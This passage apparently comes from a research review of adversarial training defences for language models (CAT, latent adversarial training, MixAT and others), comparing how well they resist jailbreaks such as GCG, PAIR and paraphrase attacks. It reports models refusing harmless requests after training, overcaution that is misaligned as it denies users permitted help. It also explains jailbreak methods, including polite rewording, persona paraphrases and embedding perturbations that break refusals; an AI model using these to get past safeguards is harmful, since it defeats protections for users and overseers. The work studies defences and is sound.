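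Other groups haven't always matched these gains. For Llama 2, Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT cut GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5%. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured a fall from 41.0% to 23.6%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found almost no effect. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests for the model without CAT, 30% for a publicly released CAT model and 32.5% for one they trained with public code. The three papers used different test requests and attack settings, but GCG had similar success rates on the model without CAT, so a much stronger attack probably doesn't explain the smaller gains. Continuous adversarial training can clearly produce resistance to text attacks, but the amount seems to depend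 heavily on the details of the training.

### Perturbing later layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of its input embeddings. Let x be the input embeddings, δ the perturbation, f the layers before the perturbed activations, and g the layers after them. Embedding training trains the model on g(f(x + δ)), while latent training trains it on g(f(x) + δ).

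In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reason that later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than the input does. A failure that is hard to trigger from the input may therefore be easy to trigger by perturbing the model's representation of the relevant concept, and a developer could train against it without finding the prompt that causes it. But many internal states don't correspond to any input, so some of the training may be wasted on states that never occur. Casper and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping perturbed activations within the range of values in the current batch.

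Their results on text generation were mixed. They trained Llama 2 on a mixture of good and bad answers, along with eight trigger phrases that produced nonsense. They then trained it on good answers alone while perturbing either its embeddings or its fourth layer (latent training). On one dataset, latent training was better than embedding perturbations at making the model forget the bad answers but worse at removing the triggers. On the other, it was better at removing the triggers and no different at making the model forget the bad answers. Some settings of both methods strengthened the triggers. The researchers did not test jailbreaks. They found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer and that it was hard to choose the perturbation size in a principled way.

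The adversary in that work only tried to make the good answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues had it push the model towards a particular harmful reply, as in CAT. They perturbed four layers of Llama 2 at once, each with its own L2 limit, and combined this with training on embedding perturbations. The combination had the best average robustness of the methods they compared, but embedding training alone had already brought most attacks' success rates below 5%, which left little to improve. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time after the combined training, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The researchers did not train a Llama 3 model on embedding perturbations alone, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the later layers.

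*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested latent training and CAT separately, though on models that classify text rather than chat models. On a film-review task, GCG succeeded less often after latent training than after CAT for all three models: 2% against 8%, 10% against 35%, and 14% against 19%. Latent training updated every weight in the model while CAT updated less than 1% of them, which may account for some of the gap.

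*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own defence with latent adversarial training on four models. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but the model with latent training was markedly less useful. The researchers' defence steers the model while it runs, so an operator can adjust the balance between safety and usefulness, whereas latent adversarial training fixes that balance in the weights.

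### A theory for linear transformers

These experiments don't explain why training against vectors that match no text should help against text attacks. Fu and Wang offered the first theoretical account in April 2026, for a much simpler problem. The prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new list whose label the model must predict. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. The model is a one-layer transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix W, which turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ.

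During training, an adversary shifts every embedded example by up to ε. At test time, the adversary instead shifts the last M examples by up to ρ each before the model embeds them, much as a suffix attack changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under the test-time attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of W after training, the factors by which W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger training budget ε gives a tighter bound because ε appears only in the denominator.

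In the formula for the trained model, the adversary adds a multiple of ε² to a matrix that is then inverted, as in ridge regression. A larger ε makes the prediction depend less on the examples, so tampering with them does less damage. If W is held fixed and ε grows without limit, the prediction approaches zero whatever the examples are. Attacks on the examples then can't change the answer, but the answer is useless, much as a chat model that refuses everything is robust but useless.

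The result is an upper bound, and its O(1) term doesn't shrink with ε, so a tighter bound doesn't prove that the actual error falls. Training also shapes W, so changing ε may change the singular values too. Fu and Wang solve the training problem for a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one, starting from a particular kind of initial weights. They also assume that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Chat models would meet this condition if each token counted as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, as in Fu and Wang's comparison.

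The more serious gap is between the attack in the proof and a text attack. In the proof, the test-time adversary makes limited, continuous changes to the inputs, and a small change to an input moves its embedding by a correspondingly small amount. A text attack swaps whole tokens, which usually moves an embedding many times further than the training budget allows. The theorem shows how robustness can carry over from one continuous space to another through a linear map, but it doesn't explain how robustness to small continuous changes carries over to large discrete ones in chat models. The adversary's goal is also different, since it tries to cause a wrong numerical output rather than a harmful reply. These differences make the theory suggestive at best as an explanation of CAT.

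Experiments on chat models also leave the prediction about ε unresolved. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger budgets made Gemma more robust and less useful, but in the appendix they report the opposite for both.

### Regularising the embedding matrix

The bound also suggests a way to improve the training. Very large singular values increase the numerator, and a very small σ_min reduces the denominator. Suppose W has two singular values and ε is negligible. The fraction involving them is 2 if both are 1, but 82 if they are 1.5 and 0.5, although their average is the same. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty proportional to Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to CAT's loss, where σ̄ is the average singular value, and call the result ER-CAT.

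They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and tried each jailbreak prompt five times. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length.

| Original / CAT / ER-CAT | GCG success | PAIR success | Preferred answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
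| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

Llama 2 improved most clearly, with much lower attack success rates and almost no further loss of usefulness. Qwen and Gemma improved slightly against these two attacks. Vicuna and Mistral were more useful than with CAT but somewhat easier to attack, and PAIR's success rate on Vicuna doubled. Llama 3.1 lost a further 16 points of usefulness, with very small gains in robustness.

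It's also unclear how much of this comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could easily produce the pattern in Vicuna and Mistral without any change to the singular values. When they varied the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1, they found no clear trend, which they attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients. A run with the lower safety weight and no penalty would have separated the two effects.

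### Refinements from May to October 2026

Later work in 2026 mostly kept the basic recipe and changed one part of it. In May, Zhang and colleagues changed how the training combines its examples. CAT averages the safety loss over a batch, so a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable can disappear among the easy ones. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

τ · log( mean of exp(Lᵢ / τ) ),

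where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th example. This gives each example a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). With τ = 1, an example whose loss is 2 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. A large τ brings back the ordinary average, and a very small one leaves only the hardest example. The method chooses τ using a limit on how far the weights may stray from equality, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

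The best version of WARDEN cut the average success rate of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG from 44.1% to 20.6% against CAPO-trained Mistral, and from 10.0% to 5.6% against CAT-trained Mistral. WARDEN also helped MixAT, which adds text attacks to the training, but MixAT had little room to improve. The evaluation again used 40 requests and left out PAIR, the attack that had succeeded most often against CAT.

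In July, He and colleagues reduced the compute per step of latent training by 29.6% with two changes. Latent training spends most of its compute searching for perturbations, so they ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed. They also froze the model and trained only a small module that edits its activations. The module had, on average, 0.0118% as many parameters as the model.

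The saving came with weaker protection. On the film-review task with Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded on 15% of inputs, compared with 2% after full latent training and 97% with no defence. For a smaller model, removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter made the perturbations almost useless for training, and GCG succeeded 89% of the time. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the method's value for chat models is still unknown.

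Chen, Wang and colleagues questioned the use of a fixed harmful reply as the target in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026). Real jailbreaks lead models to comply in many ways, for instance in code, in another language or while playing a role, but perturbations chosen to elicit "Sure, here is" mostly produce direct compliance. Their method searches for many perturbations at once without specifying a reply. It adds each one at an early layer and measures the average shift this causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. The search maximises the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. This sum is large when the shifts are strong and different from one another. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

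Chen and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers to seven text attacks on a scale up to 100. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average score was 29.4 for the original model, 10.2 after the targeted latent training of Sheshadri and colleagues, and 4.1 after the new method. The two methods differed most on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Targeted training lowered that score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the new method lowered it to 6.3.

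An ablation supports the explanation that the benefit comes from variety. Training on the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked much better than training on one perturbation with a fixed target. A lack of variety may also help explain CAT's uneven results against PAIR, since CAT always searches for a single reply to each request.

### Over-refusal and sensitivity to phrasing

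The main drawback of this training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Common multiple-choice tests of ability, such as MMLU, can miss it because they usually leave out the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU. For Gemma, CAT lowered the MMLU score only from 38.9 to 38.3, but lowered its conversation quality score from 5.76 to 4.64 out of 10.

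Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of them before training, 90% after CAPO and only 65% after CAT. The other CAT models answered at least 95%. An R2D2 model answered 42.5%, so training on text attacks doesn't prevent refusals of harmless requests and may make them more common.

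The style matters because almost all the harmful requests in the training data are commands, and the model can therefore learn to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but it explained how to build a bomb when asked "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models, so they also tested polite versions of the harmful requests. Zephyr complied with 52.5% of these before CAT and none afterwards, and Mistral's rate fell from 42.5% to 15%. With CAPO, however, Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 10%. That is a difference of only two requests, but it means Gemma's large gain against GCG did not carry over to polite rewording.

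Latent training does worse on harder tests of over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after latent training. When Chen and colleagues retrained the same model with the same method, it refused 38.4% of the requests in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
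| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted latent training | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| Target-free latent training | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Target-free training did better here, but it still roughly doubled the refusal rates of Qwen and Llama and more than tripled Mistral's. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 OR-Bench requests, separate from those in the test, which gives their method an advantage over any method trained without such requests.

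Some of the robustness gains in other papers also look smaller once over-refusal is counted. With CAPO-trained Zephyr, WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN cut the attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. With another version, the model still answered every harmless request, but attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time.

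## Does resistance to embedding attacks predict resistance to text attacks?

Resistance to embedding attacks predicts resistance to some text attacks. Models that withstand small embedding perturbations tend to withstand GCG and other attacks that add text around a harmful request but leave its wording alone. They often fail when an attacker rewords the request. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the most striking number comes from very few models.

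### What follows logically

Every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so a model that resisted all embedding inputs of a given length would also resist all texts of that length. Almost no model would pass such a test, and the results evaluators actually get imply much less about resistance to text attacks.

| Finding about embeddings | What follows about texts of the same length |
| --- | --- |
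| No input in the whole space gives a harmful answer | No text attack can succeed |
| No input within ε of a prompt gives a harmful answer | The model refuses that prompt, but other texts may succeed |
| Some input gives a harmful answer | A text that does the same may or may not exist |
| A search finds no harmful answer | Nothing certain, since the search may have failed |

The second row describes what continuous adversarial training aims for. Swapping a token usually changes the embeddings by far more than the training budget allows, so even a perfect guarantee for the ball around a prompt would, strictly speaking, cover little more than that prompt.

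There is still a reason to expect models that resist embedding attacks to resist text attacks too. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to one token's embedding. To a first approximation, a perturbation of length ε can lower the loss by at most ‖g‖ε. Replacing token v with token v′ changes the loss by about g · (E(v′) − E(v)), which can't exceed ‖g‖ times the distance between the two embeddings. Both limits shrink with ‖g‖, so training that flattens the loss around a prompt should hinder both attacks. But the approximation is poor over distances as large as those between token embeddings. It also has little bearing on an attacker who replaces the whole request with a story, since the gradient at the original prompt doesn't describe the loss around the new one.

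### The correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under GCG, a text attack. A high loss means the harmful reply stayed unlikely under attack, so the models that best resisted one attack also best resisted the other. They conclude that training on embedding attacks can be a reliable proxy for training on text attacks.

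The correlation appears to rest on four data points. With four points, the standard significance test gives a p-value of 1 − r, so an r of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives a p-value of 0.0075. A correlation of 0.99 would have a p-value of at least 0.06 with three points and at most about 0.002 with five. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation with four points runs from about 0.7 to almost 1. All the points are versions of Gemma 2B that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO at different settings.

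Some of the Gemma versions in these experiments were also badly damaged. The GCG loss ranged from nearly zero to about 14.9, and the version with the highest loss scored zero on MMLU. A model that can no longer do anything useful may assign a low probability to every harmful reply, whatever the attack. If one of the four points came from such a model, that point alone could account for much of the correlation.

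The two attacks also have the same objective, making one particular harmful reply more likely. CAPO trains the model to make such replies less likely under perturbation, so stronger training could easily raise both losses. We can infer little from this about attacks that work differently. In the same paper, training made the models more resistant to perturbations within the budget, but PAIR still succeeded against the CAT version of Mistral on most requests.

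### A comparison of 65 models

Che and colleagues tested the relationship on many more models, 65 in total, in their work on unlearning hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from the training run for each of eight unlearning methods and added one publicly released model. For every model, they measured how far each of five text attacks and six attacks on weights or internal state raised the biology score. Their embedding attack applied a bounded perturbation to the embeddings of the line that introduces the questions, and their latent attack perturbed the same line's activations at layer 5.

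Both attacks tended to work better on models where the best text attack did too. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks, which suggests that quite different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The five text attacks predicted one another better, however, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Their correlations with the other six attacks were generally weaker. Including those six did not consistently improve predictions of a model's average result against text attacks, but it did help predict each model's worst result. When the prediction used four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual worst results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The set of three attacks with the smallest error in predicting the worst case combined two text attacks with the embedding attack. For someone worried about the worst case, an embedding test therefore seems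 useful alongside text tests but a poor replacement for them.

The 65 models include groups of eight checkpoints from the same training run, which share their data and method, so the number of independent models is closer to eight. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent and treat their p-values as a rough guide. In the prediction tests, they partly addressed this by leaving out all the checkpoints of one method at a time.

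None of the five text attacks reworded the questions. GCG and two other methods searched for extra tokens, and a handwritten prompt added a heading that presented the questions as part of an answer key. PAIR normally rewrites the request, but Che and colleagues needed attacks that would work for any question, so they adapted it to write a single suffix. The results therefore don't measure resistance to rewording, the kind of attack that embedding training was least effective against in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments.

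The correlations were weaker in a harder test, which used a proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only team members from the institute could see. Pruning the model's weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text still predicted the attack's success, but the embedding and latent attacks no longer clearly did. The paper's appendix describes a different set of biology questions for this comparison, which may explain part of the drop.

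Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B on harmful requests, which bears more directly on safety training. They found no clear correlation between the text attacks and the attacks on weights or internal state, but nine models are too few to settle much. Even an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The attacks on weights and internal state did correlate well with Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. This is encouraging because Cascade is so unlike those attacks, but the result comes from the same nine models.

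### What embedding training and text training each miss

*MixAT* (2025) gives the clearest evidence of which text attacks embedding training defends against. It compares CAT with training on paraphrases, in which another model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The MixAT method combines the two by perturbing the embeddings of both the paraphrases and the plain requests. The researchers tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests with several text attacks. They also measured the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

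The averages below cover all six models in the paper: Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B, and Qwen 2.5 32B. PAP is the persuasion attack that supplied the training paraphrases, and TAP is similar to PAIR but tries several rewordings at once.

| Average over six models | No extra training | Embeddings only (CAT) | Paraphrases only | Both (MixAT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
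| GCG | 68% | 16% | 60% | 15% |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 97% | 8% | 56% | 3% |
| PAP | 66% | 35% | 11% | 1% |
| TAP | 73% | 51% | 32% | 5% |
| PAIR | 86% | 70% | 45% | 8% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 98% | 84% | 83% | 21% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98% | 56% | 87% | 53% |

The attacks in the first three rows leave the harmful request unchanged and add text around it. CAT worked very well against them, including the human-written jailbreaks, which can be long and don't use gradients. So CAT's benefit extends well beyond the small ball it trains on, and doesn't come only from making gradients harder for GCG to use. CAT was much weaker against PAP, TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the request itself. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests with CAT and 67.5% without it.

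In one example from the paper, Llama 3 refused to write an article claiming that the Khmer Rouge had been good for Cambodia, even when the researchers perturbed the request's embeddings. But it complied with a paraphrase about elderly neighbours who remembered the regime providing food and education. A tester who perturbed only the original request's embeddings would have judged the model robust on that topic.

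Paraphrase training, by contrast, did little against GCG, which still succeeded 60% of the time. It helped most against PAP, the attack that supplied its training data, and lowered the success rates of AutoDAN, TAP, PAIR and the human-written jailbreaks by roughly 40 percentage points each. With either kind of training alone, for more than four-fifths of requests, at least one attack worked. The weaknesses differed, so two models with the same overall robustness score could fail against quite different attacks.

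How MixAT combines the two methods also matters. A simpler combination used perturbed plain requests and unperturbed paraphrases. When paraphrases made up a tenth of the training on Zephyr, at least one attack worked on 47.5% of requests, compared with 22.5% when the paraphrases were perturbed too. Without any paraphrases, the figure was 75%. This fits the geometry, since perturbing a paraphrase protects a region of embedding space that perturbations of the plain request never reach.

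These comparisons are noisy. When the researchers repeated the attacks on one CAT model, PAIR's success rate was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, so small differences between cells of the table mean little. Large differences are more reliable. In a test of Zephyr that used 240 requests and left out the GCG attack, at least one attack worked on 56.2% of requests after CAT and 6.7% after MixAT.

Some of the robustness also comes from over-refusal. Models trained with MixAT answered only about half of a set of harmless requests designed to look risky. But models trained with CAT answered about as few, so extra refusals don't explain why MixAT did so much better than CAT. MixAT also left some models more vulnerable than the paper's abstract suggests. At least one attack worked on 25% of requests for Llama 3 and 52.5% for Mistral, while the abstract gives a figure below 20%.

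The discussion above concerns models trained on embedding perturbations. An embedding test may predict text failures differently in models without such training, because training a model on a test can raise its score without improving everything the score used to indicate.

### Would better text search find the same failures?

When an embedding attack succeeds and text attacks fail, either no text produces the failure or nobody has found text that does. The second explanation is plausible because there are so many possible texts. The gpt-oss models have roughly 10^106 possible twenty-token suffixes. If only one in 10^100 of these worked, there would still be about a million working suffixes, but random sampling would practically never find one.

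Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the text attacks they tried missed adversarial inputs that brute force had proved to exist. They argued from a decade of research on neural networks that someone can almost always construct an input that makes a network behave in a chosen way. If that also holds for text, many embedding failures may have text counterparts, but nobody has shown how many. Schwinn and colleagues tried converting successful adversarial embeddings to their nearest tokens, but this didn't produce text that worked as an attack.

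Text attacks have become much stronger since then. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power than usual. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences. It was 96% against one defence with a previously reported rate of 2%, and at least 71% against each of the four detectors they tested.

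Circuit breakers were among the 12, and the new text attack succeeded against them on 100% of requests. When Schwinn and colleagues tested Llama 3 with circuit breakers in 2024, three automated text attacks succeeded on no requests, while the embedding attack succeeded on all of them. The comparison is loose because the two groups didn't set out to match their tests, but it is still the best example of an embedding attack revealing a weakness that text attacks only exploited later.

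However, one example can't show that the embedding test is a good predictor, because an unlimited search breaks almost any defence. To be informative, the test would also have to identify models that later resist strong text attacks. Most of the other 11 defences are prompts, filters or protections against instructions hidden in documents, so they don't show whether refusal training holds under perturbation.

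Nasr and colleagues did not test CAT or MixAT. They point out that in image research, only training that optimises new perturbations throughout has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. CAT trains this way, and its uneven results against rewording look like the same limitation in a language model.

Even the improved automated attacks miss some failures. On a selected subset of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. The human successes prove that a working text existed in every case, so the search failed to find one in nearly a third of cases. The contest tested whether attackers could misdirect AI agents with planted instructions, and the share missed could differ for harmful requests. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise find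 in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that current text attacks still depend heavily on strategies designed by people, produce too little variety and cost a lot to run at scale.

Weak text search also distorts the correlations. Random error in one of two measurements pulls their correlation towards zero. If 60% of the variation in measured resistance to text attacks reflected real differences between models and the rest was random error, a true correlation of 0.8 with embedding resistance would appear as about 0.62. The measured correlation can also be too high if two attacks miss the same weaknesses. GCG and embedding attacks both use gradients to make a fixed reply more likely, so both may miss cases where a model would comply with a different reply. Their results would then correlate more strongly than the models' actual weaknesses to the two kinds of attack.

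### An experiment that would decide the question

A good experiment would need at least 30 separately trained models from several families, including some with ordinary refusal training, some with circuit breakers and some trained on perturbed embeddings or on paraphrases. Checkpoints from the same run shouldn't count as separate models. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.8.

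The researchers would measure each model's embedding resistance on one set of harmful requests by plotting attack success against perturbation size. They would then attack the models with text on a different set of requests, using human red-teamers and the strongest adaptive methods available, with the same effort for every model. They would have to report attacks that keep a request's wording, such as GCG, separately from attacks that change it, such as PAIR, because embedding resistance could predict resistance to the first kind well and to the second poorly.

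Embedding results would be useful here only if they improved on predictions made from information that is easier to obtain. One forecast of text-attack success would use only each model's compliance with plain requests, its GCG result and its result on a fixed set of paraphrases. Another would add the embedding curve. If the second forecast was no better on model families left out of the fitting, there would be little reason to run embedding tests for this purpose. The comparison should also be repeated without the models trained on embeddings, in case the relationship broke down only for them.

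Testing models with both embedding and text attacks would show whether embedding resistance predicts the text failures that people can find. Finding out whether any failing text exists requires a problem small enough to search completely. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are a million possible two-token suffixes per request. A standard GCG attack evaluates about 256,000 candidates, so checking every suffix would take about as many evaluations as four GCG attacks. Researchers could record which requests had a suffix that made the harmful reply likely, then run embedding attacks on the same two positions. This would show how often a request vulnerable to an embedding attack also had such a suffix, and whether that was more likely when a smaller perturbation was enough.

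## What the size and direction of a perturbation reveal about safety

The size of the smallest perturbation that breaks a refusal depends on both how strong the refusal was and how sensitive the model's answers are to the embeddings. Suppose the attacker's loss has to fall by m before the model complies, and g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the embeddings. If the loss is roughly linear, the smallest perturbation that works has a length of about m/‖g‖. A short perturbation can therefore mean that the model was already close to complying (small m) or that its answers are very sensitive to the embeddings (large ‖g‖). With m = 4, a model whose gradient has length 10 fails at a distance of 0.4, and one whose gradient has length 40 fails at 0.1, although both resist the unperturbed prompt equally well.

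Published experiments rarely allow even this simple comparison, because they also differ in how well the perturbation's direction is chosen, how many attempts are counted and what unit is used for its size.

### Changes that leave the text the same

Saglam and Kalogerias's defence shows how much changing an embedding within its token's cell can affect a model's answers. They tested it on 400 direct harmful requests from HarmBench and 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests with role play and similar framing. Whenever a moderation classifier gave the model's answer a harm score of at least 0.1 out of 1, they adjusted the embeddings for up to ten steps to lower the score.

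| Model | Flagged WildJailbreak prompts | Flagged HarmBench prompts | Average steps (WildJailbreak) | Length of one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 1.75 |

Every adjusted embedding was still nearest to its original token. Li, Fung and colleagues found the same when they adjusted embeddings to elicit harmful answers (*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, 2026).

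The step counts in the table are weak evidence for comparing the quality of the models' safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias think the counts reflect that quality, since Llama needed one step and the larger Qwen needed two. But they tuned the step length separately for each model, so Qwen's two steps could cover a distance of 5 while Llama's single step covered 1.3. The averages also include only prompts that needed adjusting, and the number of those prompts differed greatly between models.

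The changes could be large, and the embeddings still stayed in their cells because the cells themselves are large. The only limit on the total change was that the cosine between the new and original embeddings had to stay above 0.2, which allows a turn of up to 78 degrees.

It is also unclear how much the direction of the steps mattered. The method estimates a direction from eight random perturbations of the prompt, which are too few to find the best direction. An average WildJailbreak prompt has about 142 tokens, or about 580,000 embedding coordinates in Llama. If the harm score were linear, the estimated direction would have a cosine of about √(8/580,000), or 0.0037, with the best direction. That is only about three times the typical cosine for a random direction, which is about 0.0013.

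Saglam and Kalogerias found that even a single sample could give enough signal, and concluded that the direction doesn't need to be precise. But it's also possible that almost any step of the right length would work, given a few tries. They report no control with random steps of the same length and the same stopping rule, which would have tested this. They did test a defence that adds random noise to the embeddings, and it lowered Llama's flagged WildJailbreak prompts only from 218 to 199. This is some evidence that direction matters, but the comparison is uneven because the noise defence gave one answer per prompt, while their own method could make repeated attempts until an answer passed the classifier.

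### Random perturbations

Random perturbations broke refusals surprisingly often in some experiments but had little effect in another. Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found that noise in models' activations raised harmful output by up to 27%. Gu and colleagues found that random perturbations succeeded at at least one layer on 89% of prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B and 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, both safety-trained. But when Jiang and colleagues made random changes at a middle layer of three ordinary models, only 1% to 12% of requests got harmful answers, about as many as with no change.

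The number of layers explains part of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and Gu and colleagues tried each in turn. If noise succeeded on 10% of prompts at each layer, independently of the other layers, it would succeed at one or more layers for 97% of prompts. But noise at different layers tends to succeed on the same prompts, so the average success rate per layer was probably higher than 10%. At the weakest layer, noise succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts for both models.

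Those rates are still far above the ones Jiang and colleagues found, most likely because the perturbations were larger. Gu and colleagues added noise equal in length to the activation, while Jiang and colleagues limited their changes to 6% of a typical activation's length. Gu and colleagues also perturbed the activations again before each new token of the answer, and found that the effect built up as the answer grew longer.

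Some of the remaining difference could come from measurement. Gu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on only 79 of 100 sampled answers. The success rate at Llama's weakest layer also varied with the random draw, and was 42%, 56% and 65% with three different seeds.

When researchers count the best of many attempts, they also need a baseline without perturbation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the models refused under some combinations and complied under others. Trying 28 or 32 layers gives a model at least as many chances to change its answer, so if the answers were sampled at random, some of the successes that researchers attribute to noise might have happened without it.

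Gu and colleagues also tried a directed perturbation, using the gradient for a harmful opening and scaling the result to the same length as the random noise.

| Harmful answers | Random, weakest layer | Directed, weakest layer | Random, any layer | Directed, any layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety-trained | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

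The any-layer figures greatly understate the benefit of direction because they are already near 100% for random noise. At the weakest layer, direction raised the success rate by 29 points for Qwen and doubled it for Llama. However, the paper's formula adds the gradient of the loss, which should make the harmful opening less likely, not more. This may be a sign error in the text, but if the code also adds the gradient, the perturbation must have worked by disrupting the refusal in some other way.

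### Training against noise

Gu and colleagues used successful random perturbations to build a defence called layer-wise adversarial patch training. They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into a harmful one, and kept 40% of them for testing. In training, which lasted only 20 steps, they added noise at the layer where the attack had succeeded and taught the model to give its original safe answer.

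They then blend the trained weights with the original ones. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θ₁ the trained set, the final model uses

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₀,

where λ is at most 0.5. They choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy on a test of common-sense questions within five percentage points of the original.

| Safety-trained model | λ | Attack success at the weakest layer | Accuracy on school maths problems |
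| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved least, perhaps because the final model kept only a tenth of the change in its weights. The pattern was similar on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, where attack success fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

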